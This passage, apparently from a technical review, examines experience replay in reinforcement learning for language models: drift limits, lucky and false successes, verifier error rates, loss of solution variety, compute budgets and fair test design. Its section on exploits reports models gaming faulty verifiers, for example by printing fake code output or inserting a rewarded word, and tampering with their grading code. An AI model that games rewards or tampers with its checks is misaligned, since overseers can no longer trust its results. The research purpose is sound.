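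The loss seems to matter most, but a good one doesn't guarantee stability. On the same stale rollouts, ordinary clipping gave a stable but weaker model, training without clipping collapsed, and M2PO performed almost as well as training on fresh data. But when Huang and colleagues tried M2PO on rollouts up to 12 updates old, it eventually ignored nearly all tokens and the run collapsed. Limiting the age to 10 updates didn't reliably prevent this.

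That test was unusually harsh because it used only 64 rollouts per batch and ran on older GPUs, on which the generating and training software compute noticeably different probabilities. Huang and colleagues suspect that mixing rollouts of different ages in a batch also contributed. Such mixing isn't always harmful, since μ-GRPO reached 47.7% in a similar system with rollouts up to 1,024 updates old, compared with 47.9% for GRPO with nearly fresh ones.

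Unlike all the asynchronous systems, a replay buffer also uses the same output several times. The results at 256 and 1,024 updates show that old text can still be useful, but they don't show that a model can safely train on one success dozens of times. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* found that replay can make training more stable, and replay kept ExGRPO's weakest Llama run from collapsing.

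A limit based on measured drift makes more sense than one based on age. Li, Ling and colleagues measure drift as the average size of the log-ratio over the tokens written so far:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left|\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_b(o_t)}\right|$$

They use it to decide how much the age of a long rollout should count against it, since long rollouts often come from hard problems. A replay program could apply the same measure to stored successes. Computing the measure requires only the recorded probabilities and one pass of the current model over the stored text.

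### Warning signs and what to try

These signs are worth logging separately for fresh and replayed outputs. The suggested controls combine the findings above, but no study has tested them together.

- **The effective sample size falls compared with fresh data.** Scale the learning rate by the square root of the fall, and draw fewer outputs with high drift.
- **The average ratio on tokens from failures drops well below 1.** Stop replaying failures, or drop any failed output that contains a token with a ratio below 0.0001.
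- **Clipping removes more and more tokens while accuracy levels off.** Raise the upper limit for successes, or limit the average drift of the batch as M2PO does.
- **Entropy falls faster after replay begins.** Lower the replay share and raise the upper clipping limit, but don't loosen the lower one.
- **The average age of replayed outputs keeps rising.** Multiply priorities by $e^{-\text{age}/\tau}$, and try at least two values of $\tau$.
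- **Replay does worse than no replay without any sign of collapse.** Shorten the age limit or store only successes, and check that every batch still contains enough fresh outputs.
- **Successive updates point in increasingly similar directions late in training.** In Song and colleagues' runs near the stability boundary, this appeared only shortly before the collapse. Save a checkpoint, and reduce the delay or the learning rate.
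- **The KL divergence and the size of the gradient jump as reward falls.** The collapse has begun. Return to a checkpoint from before the effective sample size fell, remove the most drifted outputs, and restart with a smaller product of delay and learning rate.

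## When replay teaches lucky, false or repetitive solutions

A success can be a bad example from the moment the model writes it, so removing stale outputs doesn't make a buffer safe. Its reasoning may be wrong even though its answer is right, or the verifier may have passed a wrong answer. Even a sound solution can do harm if the model ends up writing little else. Ordinary training also reinforces bad successes, but it uses each one only once or a few times, while replay keeps reinforcing it.

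### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that compares only final answers rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of the rewarded answers on hard problems. If a model solves a four-option question by sound reasoning once in 1,000 attempts and guesses the rest of the time, it produces about 250 lucky answers for every sound one.

Open-ended maths answers are harder to guess, but models still often reach correct ones through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check the reasoning behind correct answers from three other models. It found errors in 20–40% of cases, most often on problems that the models seldom solved. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% even as accuracy rose.

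Zhan and colleagues warn that replay can turn such successes into a "snowball effect". Each replay makes the flawed pattern more likely, so more of the new successes that enter the buffer contain it. Their main example is useless code in maths answers. One problem gives three lengths in a triangle and asks for the length of a side, which is 25. In one rewarded solution, the model set up equations that it didn't solve, wrote a Python program, and then wrote "[25]" as the program's output. The program couldn't have printed that, because 25 doesn't satisfy the equation the program was supposed to solve.

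The same judge model found that correct answers with code blocks were less likely to have valid reasoning:

| Problems | Valid reasoning, no code | Valid reasoning, with code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| Medium | 64.7% | 54.5% |
| Hard | 56.1% | 47.4% |

These figures come from training without replay, so they show that lucky successes are common but not that a buffer multiplies them. In the closest test of replay, ExGRPO replayed each question's highest-entropy success, which is more likely to be lucky, instead of its lowest-entropy one. Accuracy fell, but it was hardly lower than with a randomly chosen success and no lower than without replay. The snowball effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

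#### What to do with a doubtful success

Ding and colleagues tried treating flawed successes as failures. Accuracy on AIME problems rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model that can't yet write sound ones but hold it back later. Their full method therefore gives a reward of 1 to a sound success, 0 to a flawed one and −1 to a failure. A flawed success has a positive advantage only when failures outnumber sound successes in its group.

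This rule doesn't help with a lone success. In a group with one flawed success and seven failures, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0. The program therefore has to deal with doubtful successes when storing them.

Successes on hard prompts are rare enough that a language model can check the reasoning in each one before it enters the buffer. A person should also read a sample, because Ding and colleagues found that many judge models are too critical and flag trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. Discarding a sound success could waste the 1,000 rollouts it took to find. A sensible compromise, which nobody seems to have tested, is to keep a doubtful success while it is the only one for its prompt, replay it only a few times, and replace it when a sound one appears.

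### Wrong answers that the verifier passes

Suppose the model truly solves a problem with probability $p$, and the verifier wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the failures. Out of $n$ rollouts, the buffer gets $np$ true successes and $nf(1-p)$ false ones, so the false share is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

| True success rate p | False share at f = 0.1% | at f = 1% | at f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
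| 10% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

About half of the stored successes are false when $f$ is close to $p$. An error rate that hardly matters on ordinary problems can therefore ruin a buffer of rare successes.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers makes this worse. If $p$ and $f$ are both 0.1% and the verifier rejects half of the true successes, the false share rises from 50% to 67%. Such a high rejection rate is realistic on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

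#### How often verifiers are wrong

Error rates vary greatly between kinds of verifier. Gupta and Joshi report these figures for maths:

| Verifier | Failures passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The first two rows come from the same benchmark and the third from a different test with artificially corrupted answers, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Software tests also miss errors. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were actually wrong. For 28.5% of the bugs sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect fix that passed the tests.

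Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, can hide the problem because it depends on how many of the tested answers are right. Gupta and Joshi give a precision of at least 99% for rule-based maths checkers. If half of the tested answers were right and the checker accepted 90% of the right ones, 99% precision would mean that it also accepted about 0.9% of the wrong ones ($f$). If only 0.1% of answers were right, about 91% of those the same checker added to the buffer would be false successes.

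An average error rate also doesn't show which prompts have the errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a real test suite makes persistent mistakes on particular tasks. The false successes in the buffer will therefore keep coming from the same prompts, the ones with faulty tests.

Training without replay can tolerate many random errors in rewards. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on a maths benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although a Llama model collapsed at 30%. This tolerance probably doesn't carry over to replay. The effects of random errors mostly cancel out because they reward many unrelated wrong answers, but replaying one of those answers from a buffer trains the model on the same mistake repeatedly.

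#### Exploits that spread during training

Verifier errors do more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on long decimal sums with deliberately faulty verifiers. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 it was passing nearly all wrong answers. Almost every rollout then got the same reward, and progress stalled.

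Another verifier rewarded any output that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its output, similar to the useless code that Zhan and colleagues found. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

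How often the rewarded pattern appeared at the start, and whether outputs with that pattern were better or worse than average, mattered more than the verifier's initial error rate, which didn't predict these outcomes. Rare patterns in worse-than-average outputs faded during training and did no harm.

A replay buffer could remove the protection that rarity gives against exploits. In ordinary training, a rare exploit is rewarded only when the model writes it, so it is reinforced little before better solutions replace it. Once it is in the buffer, each replay reinforces it at full strength, however rarely the model writes it. Replay speeds up learning from rare true successes in the same way.

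Models can turn to exploits when honest solutions rarely succeed. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied programming tasks where models could tamper with the code that graded them. The models first tried tampering, then temporarily went back to solving the tasks. When honest solutions still earned little reward, they tampered again using new strategies.

None of these experiments used a replay buffer. The closest comparison is *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), which fine-tuned models on stored solutions before reinforcement learning. When as few as 1% of those solutions cheated, models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the behavior. But Gupta and Joshi, summarizing the study, count cheating in only two of six cases with this fine-tuning and two of eight with reinforcement learning alone.

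#### Checking successes a second time

When successes are rare, checking each one a second time adds little compute. If $p$ and $f$ are both 0.1%, 1,000 rollouts produce about two apparent successes. Checking each one with as much compute as 50 rollouts would add only 10% to the compute used for generation. If the check catches 90% of the false successes and keeps all the true ones, the false share of the buffer falls from 50% to 9%.

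The second checker should work differently from the first. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, used as judges, made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. For code, the second check could be a larger set of tests that the model can't modify. For maths, a judge that reads the reasoning can supplement a program that compares answers.

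Occasional accurate checks during training may not be enough. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate verifier at every tenth step, they mostly prevented the stall but not the collapse. Preventing the collapse required an accurate check at every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. An advantage of a buffer is that the program can check each success before replaying it.

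Someone should inspect a random sample of replayed outputs to estimate how many false successes remain, with a separate sample for hard prompts. The sample should come from replays because a single false success can be replayed many times. If 30 independently chosen outputs are all sound, the 95% upper limit on the false share is still 9.5%; with 100, it is 3.0%. If the inspection leads someone to correct the verifier, the program should re-score the whole buffer, because the stored rewards still contain the old mistakes.

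### Too few different solutions

Replaying even sound solutions can reduce the variety of what a model writes. Making some solutions more likely makes others less likely, and those may include correct solutions that the model rarely writes.

Ordinary training already has this problem. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update reinforces some solutions to a problem while missing a rare one. Let $p$ be the total success rate and $\tau$ the probability of the rare solution. A group of size $G$ is mixed but doesn't contain the rare solution with probability

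$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G$$

The first term is the probability that the rare solution is missing. The other two subtract the cases where all the rollouts succeed in other ways or all of them fail. With $p$ = 50% and $\tau$ = 1%, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, and 28% for groups of 128, so the common group size of 8 is close to the worst choice. Very small groups are often not mixed, so they cause fewer updates, and very large ones usually contain the rare solution.

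Training a 7-billion-parameter model gave a similar pattern. The last column shows how much less likely a fixed set of rare correct solutions became, on a logarithmic scale:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Loss of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% | 0 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |
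| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 0.46 |

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-k/G)^{\gamma}$, where $k$ is the number of successes, $G$ is the group size and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. A group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its normal weight, while a group with seven keeps 35%. Across nine combinations of model and training method, this raised average pass@256 on maths by 3.9 points without lowering average pass@1. But in the experiment above, reducing the learning rate to match F-GRPO's average update size raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2%. Smaller updates could therefore avoid most of the loss.

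F-GRPO has no buffer, but its analysis suggests that replay could help if the buffer holds the rare solution, because the program can then include that solution in any update. Replay could also hurt if the buffer holds only common solutions, since it would add to the pressure against the rare one.

#### Replay that preserves variety

*DyJR* (2026) uses stored successes to stop the model from losing solutions it could recently write. The program keeps successes for at most eight steps and adds a penalty to the usual GRPO update. For each stored token, let $u$ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The penalty is

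$$u\ln u-(u+1)\ln\frac{u+1}{2}$$

and reducing it changes the token's log-probability in proportion to

$$-u\ln\frac{2u}{u+1}$$

This push is zero at $u=1$. It raises the probability of a token that has become less likely and lowers the probability of one that has become more likely. DyJR therefore holds a stored solution near its original probability, while ordinary replay keeps making it more likely.

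With a 4-billion-parameter model, average maths accuracy over three runs was 34.1% with DyJR, 32.6% with ExGRPO, 31.8% with RLEP and 29.8% with GRPO. On two sets of database questions, with one run each, DyJR's pass@16 was 72.9% compared with GRPO's 68.4%, and 87.3% compared with 80.3%. Both gains were larger than those in pass@1.

The most direct evidence on variety comes from 50 maths problems with 16 solutions each, which a language model sorted by strategy. The original model used more than one strategy on 78% of the problems, compared with 12% after GRPO and 58% after DyJR. The count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so not all of this variety is useful.

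DyJR doesn't solve the problem of rare success, though. Its replay only keeps solutions from becoming less likely, so it can't raise a success rate of 1 in 1,000. It also fills its buffer from the prompts with the highest success rates first, so a prompt's only success gets in only if there is space left.

#### When ordinary replay increases variety

Some ordinary replay methods have raised pass@k. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed buffer preserves entropy, and *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a summary of that work, adds that pass@k improved more than pass@1. Yoo and colleagues also saw larger gains in pass@k. In the FreshPER experiments, replay provided so much variety that the usual bonus for high entropy made the policies too random, so *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* recommends removing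 the bonus.

ExGRPO's entropy dropped sharply early in training when Zhan and colleagues removed policy shaping. *DyJR* found that RLEP became less concentrated on the most likely tokens when it replayed answers from a short buffer of recent successes.

The difference probably depends on what the buffer holds and how often the program uses it. Recent outputs from a less settled version of the model can restore some variety, especially if the program uses each one only once or twice, as Yoo and colleagues' did. Replaying the only success on a hard prompt dozens of times is much more likely to make the model's outputs less varied, but none of these studies tests that case separately.

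#### Limits on entries and uses

Two measurements can reveal narrowing. The first is pass@k at a large k on problems outside the training set, because pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. The second is the similarity between stored solutions and new rollouts on the same prompts. If the new rollouts increasingly repeat the stored wording, the model is memorising it.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of successes stored per prompt and the number of times the program replays each one. Five successes and ten replays are reasonable starting points, though no study has established the best values. The stored successes should use different strategies where possible, since repeating one also reinforces its incidental wording. When a success reaches its replay limit, the program can go back to sampling the prompt. Limiting replays also reduces the harm from a lucky or false success that passed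 every check.

Retiring a prompt once the model solves it reliably prevents further repetition. However, a prompt that suddenly goes from almost no successes to all successes needs to be inspected before it is retired, because learning an exploit would produce the same jump as learning a real solution.

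## Testing whether replay paid for itself

A run with replay trains on more or older text than an ordinary run, so a higher score at the same training step doesn't show that replay was worthwhile. Using the same compute for fresh rollouts might have achieved more. Judging a claimed gain therefore starts with comparing the text and compute each run used.

### Three budgets

Three quantities matter, and replay can save one while using more of another:

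- **Rollouts generated.** Tokens are a better unit than rollouts, because replay can change the length of answers. In the runs of Yoo and colleagues, replay raised the length of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 23–34% compared with GRPO.
- **Tokens trained on.** A replayed rollout counts again each time the program uses it.
- **Wall-clock time.** This also depends on the hardware and on how long some GPUs wait for others.

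A program can add stored rollouts to a fresh batch or use them to replace part of it. The table measures compute in units of training on one rollout:

| One training step | Rollouts generated | Rollouts trained on | Compute if generating a rollout costs 4 units | Compute if it costs 0.6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| 500 stored rollouts added | 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 | 2,100 |
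| 400 fresh rollouts replaced | 600 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 1,360 |

Adding stored rollouts requires no extra generation, but it raises total compute by 10% or 31%, so the model has to learn more per step to make up for it. Replacing fresh rollouts with stored ones cuts total compute by 32% or 15%, which helps as long as the model doesn't learn much less per step.

The two figures correspond to generation taking 80% and about 37% of the compute. *RL Experience Replay* reports that the share is over 80% in some systems. In the ordinary GRPO runs that Tian and colleagues compared with μ-GRPO, generation took between 37% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. This share limits how much replay can save, so it is worth measuring before building a buffer.

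In published results, some methods have saved much more on one budget than on another. Wan and colleagues' BAPO used 38% as many rollouts as dynamic sampling but saved only about a quarter of the time. μ-GRPO generated and trained on as many rollouts as GRPO, but saved time by switching between generating and training 4 times instead of 1,024.

Some costs fall outside the run altogether, such as the earlier run that supplied Zhang and colleagues with stored answers for RLEP.

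### How much replay is cheapest?

In *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (ICML 2026), Charles Arnal and four colleagues work out how much replay gives the most progress for a given amount of compute. In their system, some GPUs generate rollouts and add them to a buffer that drops the oldest first. Other GPUs train on rollouts drawn at random from the buffer. These rollouts stay in the buffer after being drawn, so each can be used several times.

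Suppose each update trains on $B$ rollouts while the system generates $R$ new ones, and the buffer holds $N$. The noise in the update is then proportional to

$$\bar\sigma^2(N/R)\left(\frac1B+\frac1N+\frac{\rho}{R}\right)$$

Each part stands for a different cost of replay:

- $\bar\sigma^2(N/R)$ is the average noise from one stored rollout. It grows with staleness, and $N/R$ is the number of updates that the buffer spans.
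- $1/B$ and $1/N$ are the noise from averaging over a small batch and from drawing on a small buffer.
- $\rho/R$ reflects lost variety. Earlier rollouts shaped the model that wrote the later ones, so they are not independent, and $\rho$ measures how strongly they are related.

An update costs $B+\mu R$, where $\mu$ is the cost of generating a rollout divided by the cost of training on it. For small learning rates, the best design minimises cost times noise. With $x=N/R$ and $y=B/R$, that product is proportional to

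$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(1+\frac{y}{\mu}\right)\left(\frac1y+\frac1x+\rho\right)$$

The replay ratio $y$ is the average number of times the program trains on each rollout. Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives the best ratio:

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

For example, take $\mu=4$, a buffer that spans 10 updates, and $\rho=0.15$. The best ratio is $\sqrt{4/0.25}=4$, so the program should use each rollout four times on average. Compared with $y=1$ and the same buffer, the product of cost and noise falls by 36%. The saving shrinks quickly when generation is cheaper:

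| Generation's share of compute without reuse | μ | Best replay ratio | Saving compared with a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4.0 | 36% |
| 67% | 2 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 37% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4% |

The value of $\rho$ here is invented, so the table shows only the trend. The best buffer size depends on how fast old rollouts become noisy. In the first row, a buffer spanning 10 updates is best if the standard deviation of the noise grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in buffer size. If it grows more than about threefold, the smallest buffer is best.

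The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. *RL Experience Replay* compares a baseline of six generating GPUs and two training GPUs with a replay version that used five for generating and three for training. If the baseline split was balanced, $\mu$ was 3 and the replay version used each rollout 1.8 times on average. Each update then took a third less compute in total, and 44% less for generation.

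With replay, the model learned slightly less per update but more per unit of compute. It reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less compute. *RL Experience Replay* describes this as a reduction in generation compute, so if generation took three-quarters of the total compute, the total would fall by about 30%.

Larger buffers also made learning slower but steadier, and sometimes raised peak accuracy. Reserving part of the buffer for correct rollouts made training even more efficient, which fits the finding that old incorrect rollouts do the most harm. Replacing GRPO's loss with the lowered-baseline loss from Arnal's earlier work made training more stable when rollouts were reused heavily. The last two results are preliminary.

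### A cheaper run or a rescued one?

A 40% saving in compute means the run without replay reached the same accuracy with about 1.7 times as much. That run was therefore learning, so the result can't show that replay gets a stalled run learning again.

To show that replay saves compute, researchers have to measure how much compute training takes to reach a fixed accuracy with and without replay. To show that replay rescues a run that would otherwise stay stuck, they need a baseline without replay that still fails to improve when given at least as much compute. They also have to show that the model learned to solve problems it almost never solved before, because improvement on moderately hard problems could raise the average just as much.

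Uniform replay at a ratio of 1.8 would help little on a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000. Each success would contribute to 1.8 updates on average instead of one, and groups in which every rollout failed would still provide no learning signal, however often the program drew them. In the one-parameter model, replaying a stored success at every step cut the climb from about 1,000 units of time to 8. Using every rollout 1.8 times would cut it only to about 560.

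The compute argument for replay gets stronger as successes get rarer. At a success rate of 1% and with groups of 8, only 7.7% of groups contain both successes and failures. Suppose generating a rollout takes 4 times as much compute as training on it ($\mu = 4$). If the program drops the other groups before training, $\mu$ rises to about 52 for each useful rollout, and the formula's best replay ratio rises from 4 to about 14. This is an extrapolation, since the formula ignores the damage from repeating a lucky or false success.

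### ReFlow: when throughput includes replayed text

*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) used replay mainly to keep GPUs busy. In asynchronous training, the training GPUs often wait for a few very long rollouts to finish. During this wait, ReFlow trains on rollouts it has already used, which can make up as much as half of each batch. It gives them half the usual weight, so they contribute one third of the update when they make up half the batch. The buffer keeps only rollouts from the latest two versions of the model.

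ReFlow can also move GPUs between generating and training in 6 to 9 seconds, whereas restarting the software takes minutes. Its throughput was 1.07 to 2.06 times that of three other systems in tests on maths and programming tasks, which used models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and up to 128 GPUs.

That throughput counts every token the trainer processes, including replayed ones, so a higher throughput doesn't necessarily mean the model learned faster. If half of a batch is replayed, a trainer running at 2.06 times the baseline throughput processes only 1.03 times as many new tokens per second as the baseline. At 1.19 times, it processes about 40% fewer.

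Reward plotted against wall-clock time is better evidence. ReFlow reached similar rewards earlier than the other systems, on maths with an 8-billion-parameter model and on programming with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were rewards on the training tasks, though, so they don't measure how well the models did on new problems.

It's also unclear how much of the speed-up came from replay. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training GPUs were idle 56% of the time in one comparison system and 16% in ReFlow. The comparison system's generating GPUs were idle less than 4% of the time, so moving some GPUs from training to generation would probably have made it faster without any replay. Testing ReFlow with replay switched off would separate the effect of replay from the effect of how the GPUs were divided, but Tian, Su and colleagues don't report such a test.

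Replay can make learning worse and training slower. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts slowed training and worsened final performance. RePO, which sometimes beats GRPO, takes about 15% longer to train because of its extra updates.

### Setup errors that can reverse a result

Even with equal budgets, a mistake in the code can decide which method wins, as happened in a comparison described in *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026). Pan was testing SAN, a method for learning from old rollouts without their recorded probabilities. SAN reduces the weight of any token that is less probable under the current model than the average token in the same output. Pan compared it mainly with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which uses the importance ratio but caps it at 2.

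SAN first finished ahead in two separate training programs. Pan then read the launch scripts and logs line by line and found four errors:

| Error | What looked normal in the logs | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The clipped baseline measured its ratio against freshly recomputed probabilities, not the recorded ones | The clip removed no tokens | The baseline had no correction for old data and ended at 10–28% accuracy, while TIS ended at 76–79% |
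| The setting for the order of the data never reached the TIS runs | Three runs gave three different scores | SAN and its variants led by 2.5 points on average, which fell to 0.9 after the fix |
| The replay queue used its first batch for 33 updates | The age of the data followed the plan | TIS ended with a reward of 0, which rose to 0.70 after the fix |
| Two variants of SAN used a different loss from the one described | Training ran normally | The scores stayed the same, but the comparison no longer tested a single change |

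The first error, an easy one to make with a replay buffer, was to recompute the old probabilities with the current model just before the update. Every ratio is then exactly 1, so the update treats a stored success as if the current model had just generated it. The error showed in the fact that clipping removed nothing while the KL divergence between the generating and training models grew to 7 to 9 per token.

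The third error accidentally separated the effects of repetition from those of staleness. Both versions of the queue gave each update data of the same age, but one repeated its first 48 rollouts for 33 updates and the other used a new batch every time. All four TIS runs with repetition collapsed, and both runs without it kept learning. SAN was stable in both cases. This is some of the most direct evidence that repeating old data can cause a collapse that age alone doesn't. But the runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, with a high learning rate and batches that included failures, so they don't show how often a program can safely replay a success.

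After the corrections, SAN and TIS scored about the same in one training program, while SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in the other. In a single pair of runs, doubling the learning rate in the first program put TIS 10 points ahead of a SAN variant.

Pan recommends seven checks. The most useful for a replay experiment are comparing ratios with the recorded probabilities, printing the settings each run actually received, and counting the distinct rollouts used. It also helps to check each loss against its equation on a fixed example, and to find the learning rates at which the baseline is stable before comparing anything with it.

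### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs at least four versions. The numbers below assume that generating a rollout costs four times as much as training on it:

| Version | Fresh rollouts per step | Replayed rollouts per step | Compute per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Uniform replay | 1,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Prioritised replay | 1,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Extra sampling | 1,100 | 0 | 5,500 |

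Comparing prioritised replay with uniform replay shows whether the choice of rollouts matters, and comparing it with extra sampling shows whether replay is the better use of compute. Here the extra-sampling version gets only 10% more fresh rollouts, so it is easy to beat. If generation took 0.6 units, it would get 31% more. The extra-sampling version should make the best use of its rollouts, for instance by drawing new prompts to replace groups whose rollouts all got the same reward.

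Two further versions would help explain a gain from replay. One stores nothing and trains more than once on some of the fresh rollouts, to test whether the gain comes just from more training. The other, like *Prompt replay*, reuses chosen prompts but has the current model write new answers. If it does as well as replay, the gain didn't come from the stored text.

A test of replay has to include some problems hard enough for ordinary training to stall. The two easy tasks in the FreshPER experiments, for example, left almost no room for replay to help.

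Three random seeds per version are too few to confirm a small gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two versions has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. Giving each version the same data order and comparing the runs in pairs can reduce the noise.

Reporting a run's best checkpoint favours unstable methods because it hides a later collapse. Pan's uncorrected baseline peaked at 73–74%, only a few points below the final scores of TIS, and then collapsed. Reporting the best checkpoint also inflates the score. Tian and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best benchmark average. If a model's true accuracy stayed constant and each measurement had an independent error of about 1 point, the best of 20 would be about 1.9 points too high. Researchers should use a separate set of problems to choose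 the checkpoint, and also report the final score.

**Pass@k.** The test should also include pass@k at a large k, with the same number of attempts for every version.

**Initial success rate.** The results should be grouped by whether the model at first solved a problem never, rarely, or often. Making 128 attempts at each of 500 problems takes 64,000 rollouts, about 16% of the number that Yoo and colleagues generated in a 200-step run without replay. Half of the attempts can be used to sort the problems and the other half to measure the starting rates, so that luck in the sorting doesn't look like a change in ability. Some of the problems should be outside the training set, because replay could raise scores on replayed problems by making the model memorise stored answers.

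Published studies usually include a version without replay, but few compare replay with extra sampling at equal total compute. Yoo and colleagues included uniform replay at equal volume and found that replay slightly outperformed GRPO at equal training tokens, but they left the comparison with extra sampling to future work. Wan and colleagues and Mao and colleagues did test dynamic sampling, but it generated 2.6 to 4.3 times as many rollouts as their own methods in the comparisons described earlier. Those results show that replay can use fewer rollouts, but they don't show which method would perform better with the same compute.

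Repeated runs are also scarce, especially in tests of single design choices. The FreshPER experiments used one seed throughout, and Yoo and colleagues used one for each of their design tests. Several studies of old data, including those by Zheng and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, report the best checkpoint instead of the last. Even fewer studies split results by initial success rate. Wan and colleagues tracked problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, but eight attempts are too few to show that successes are rare.
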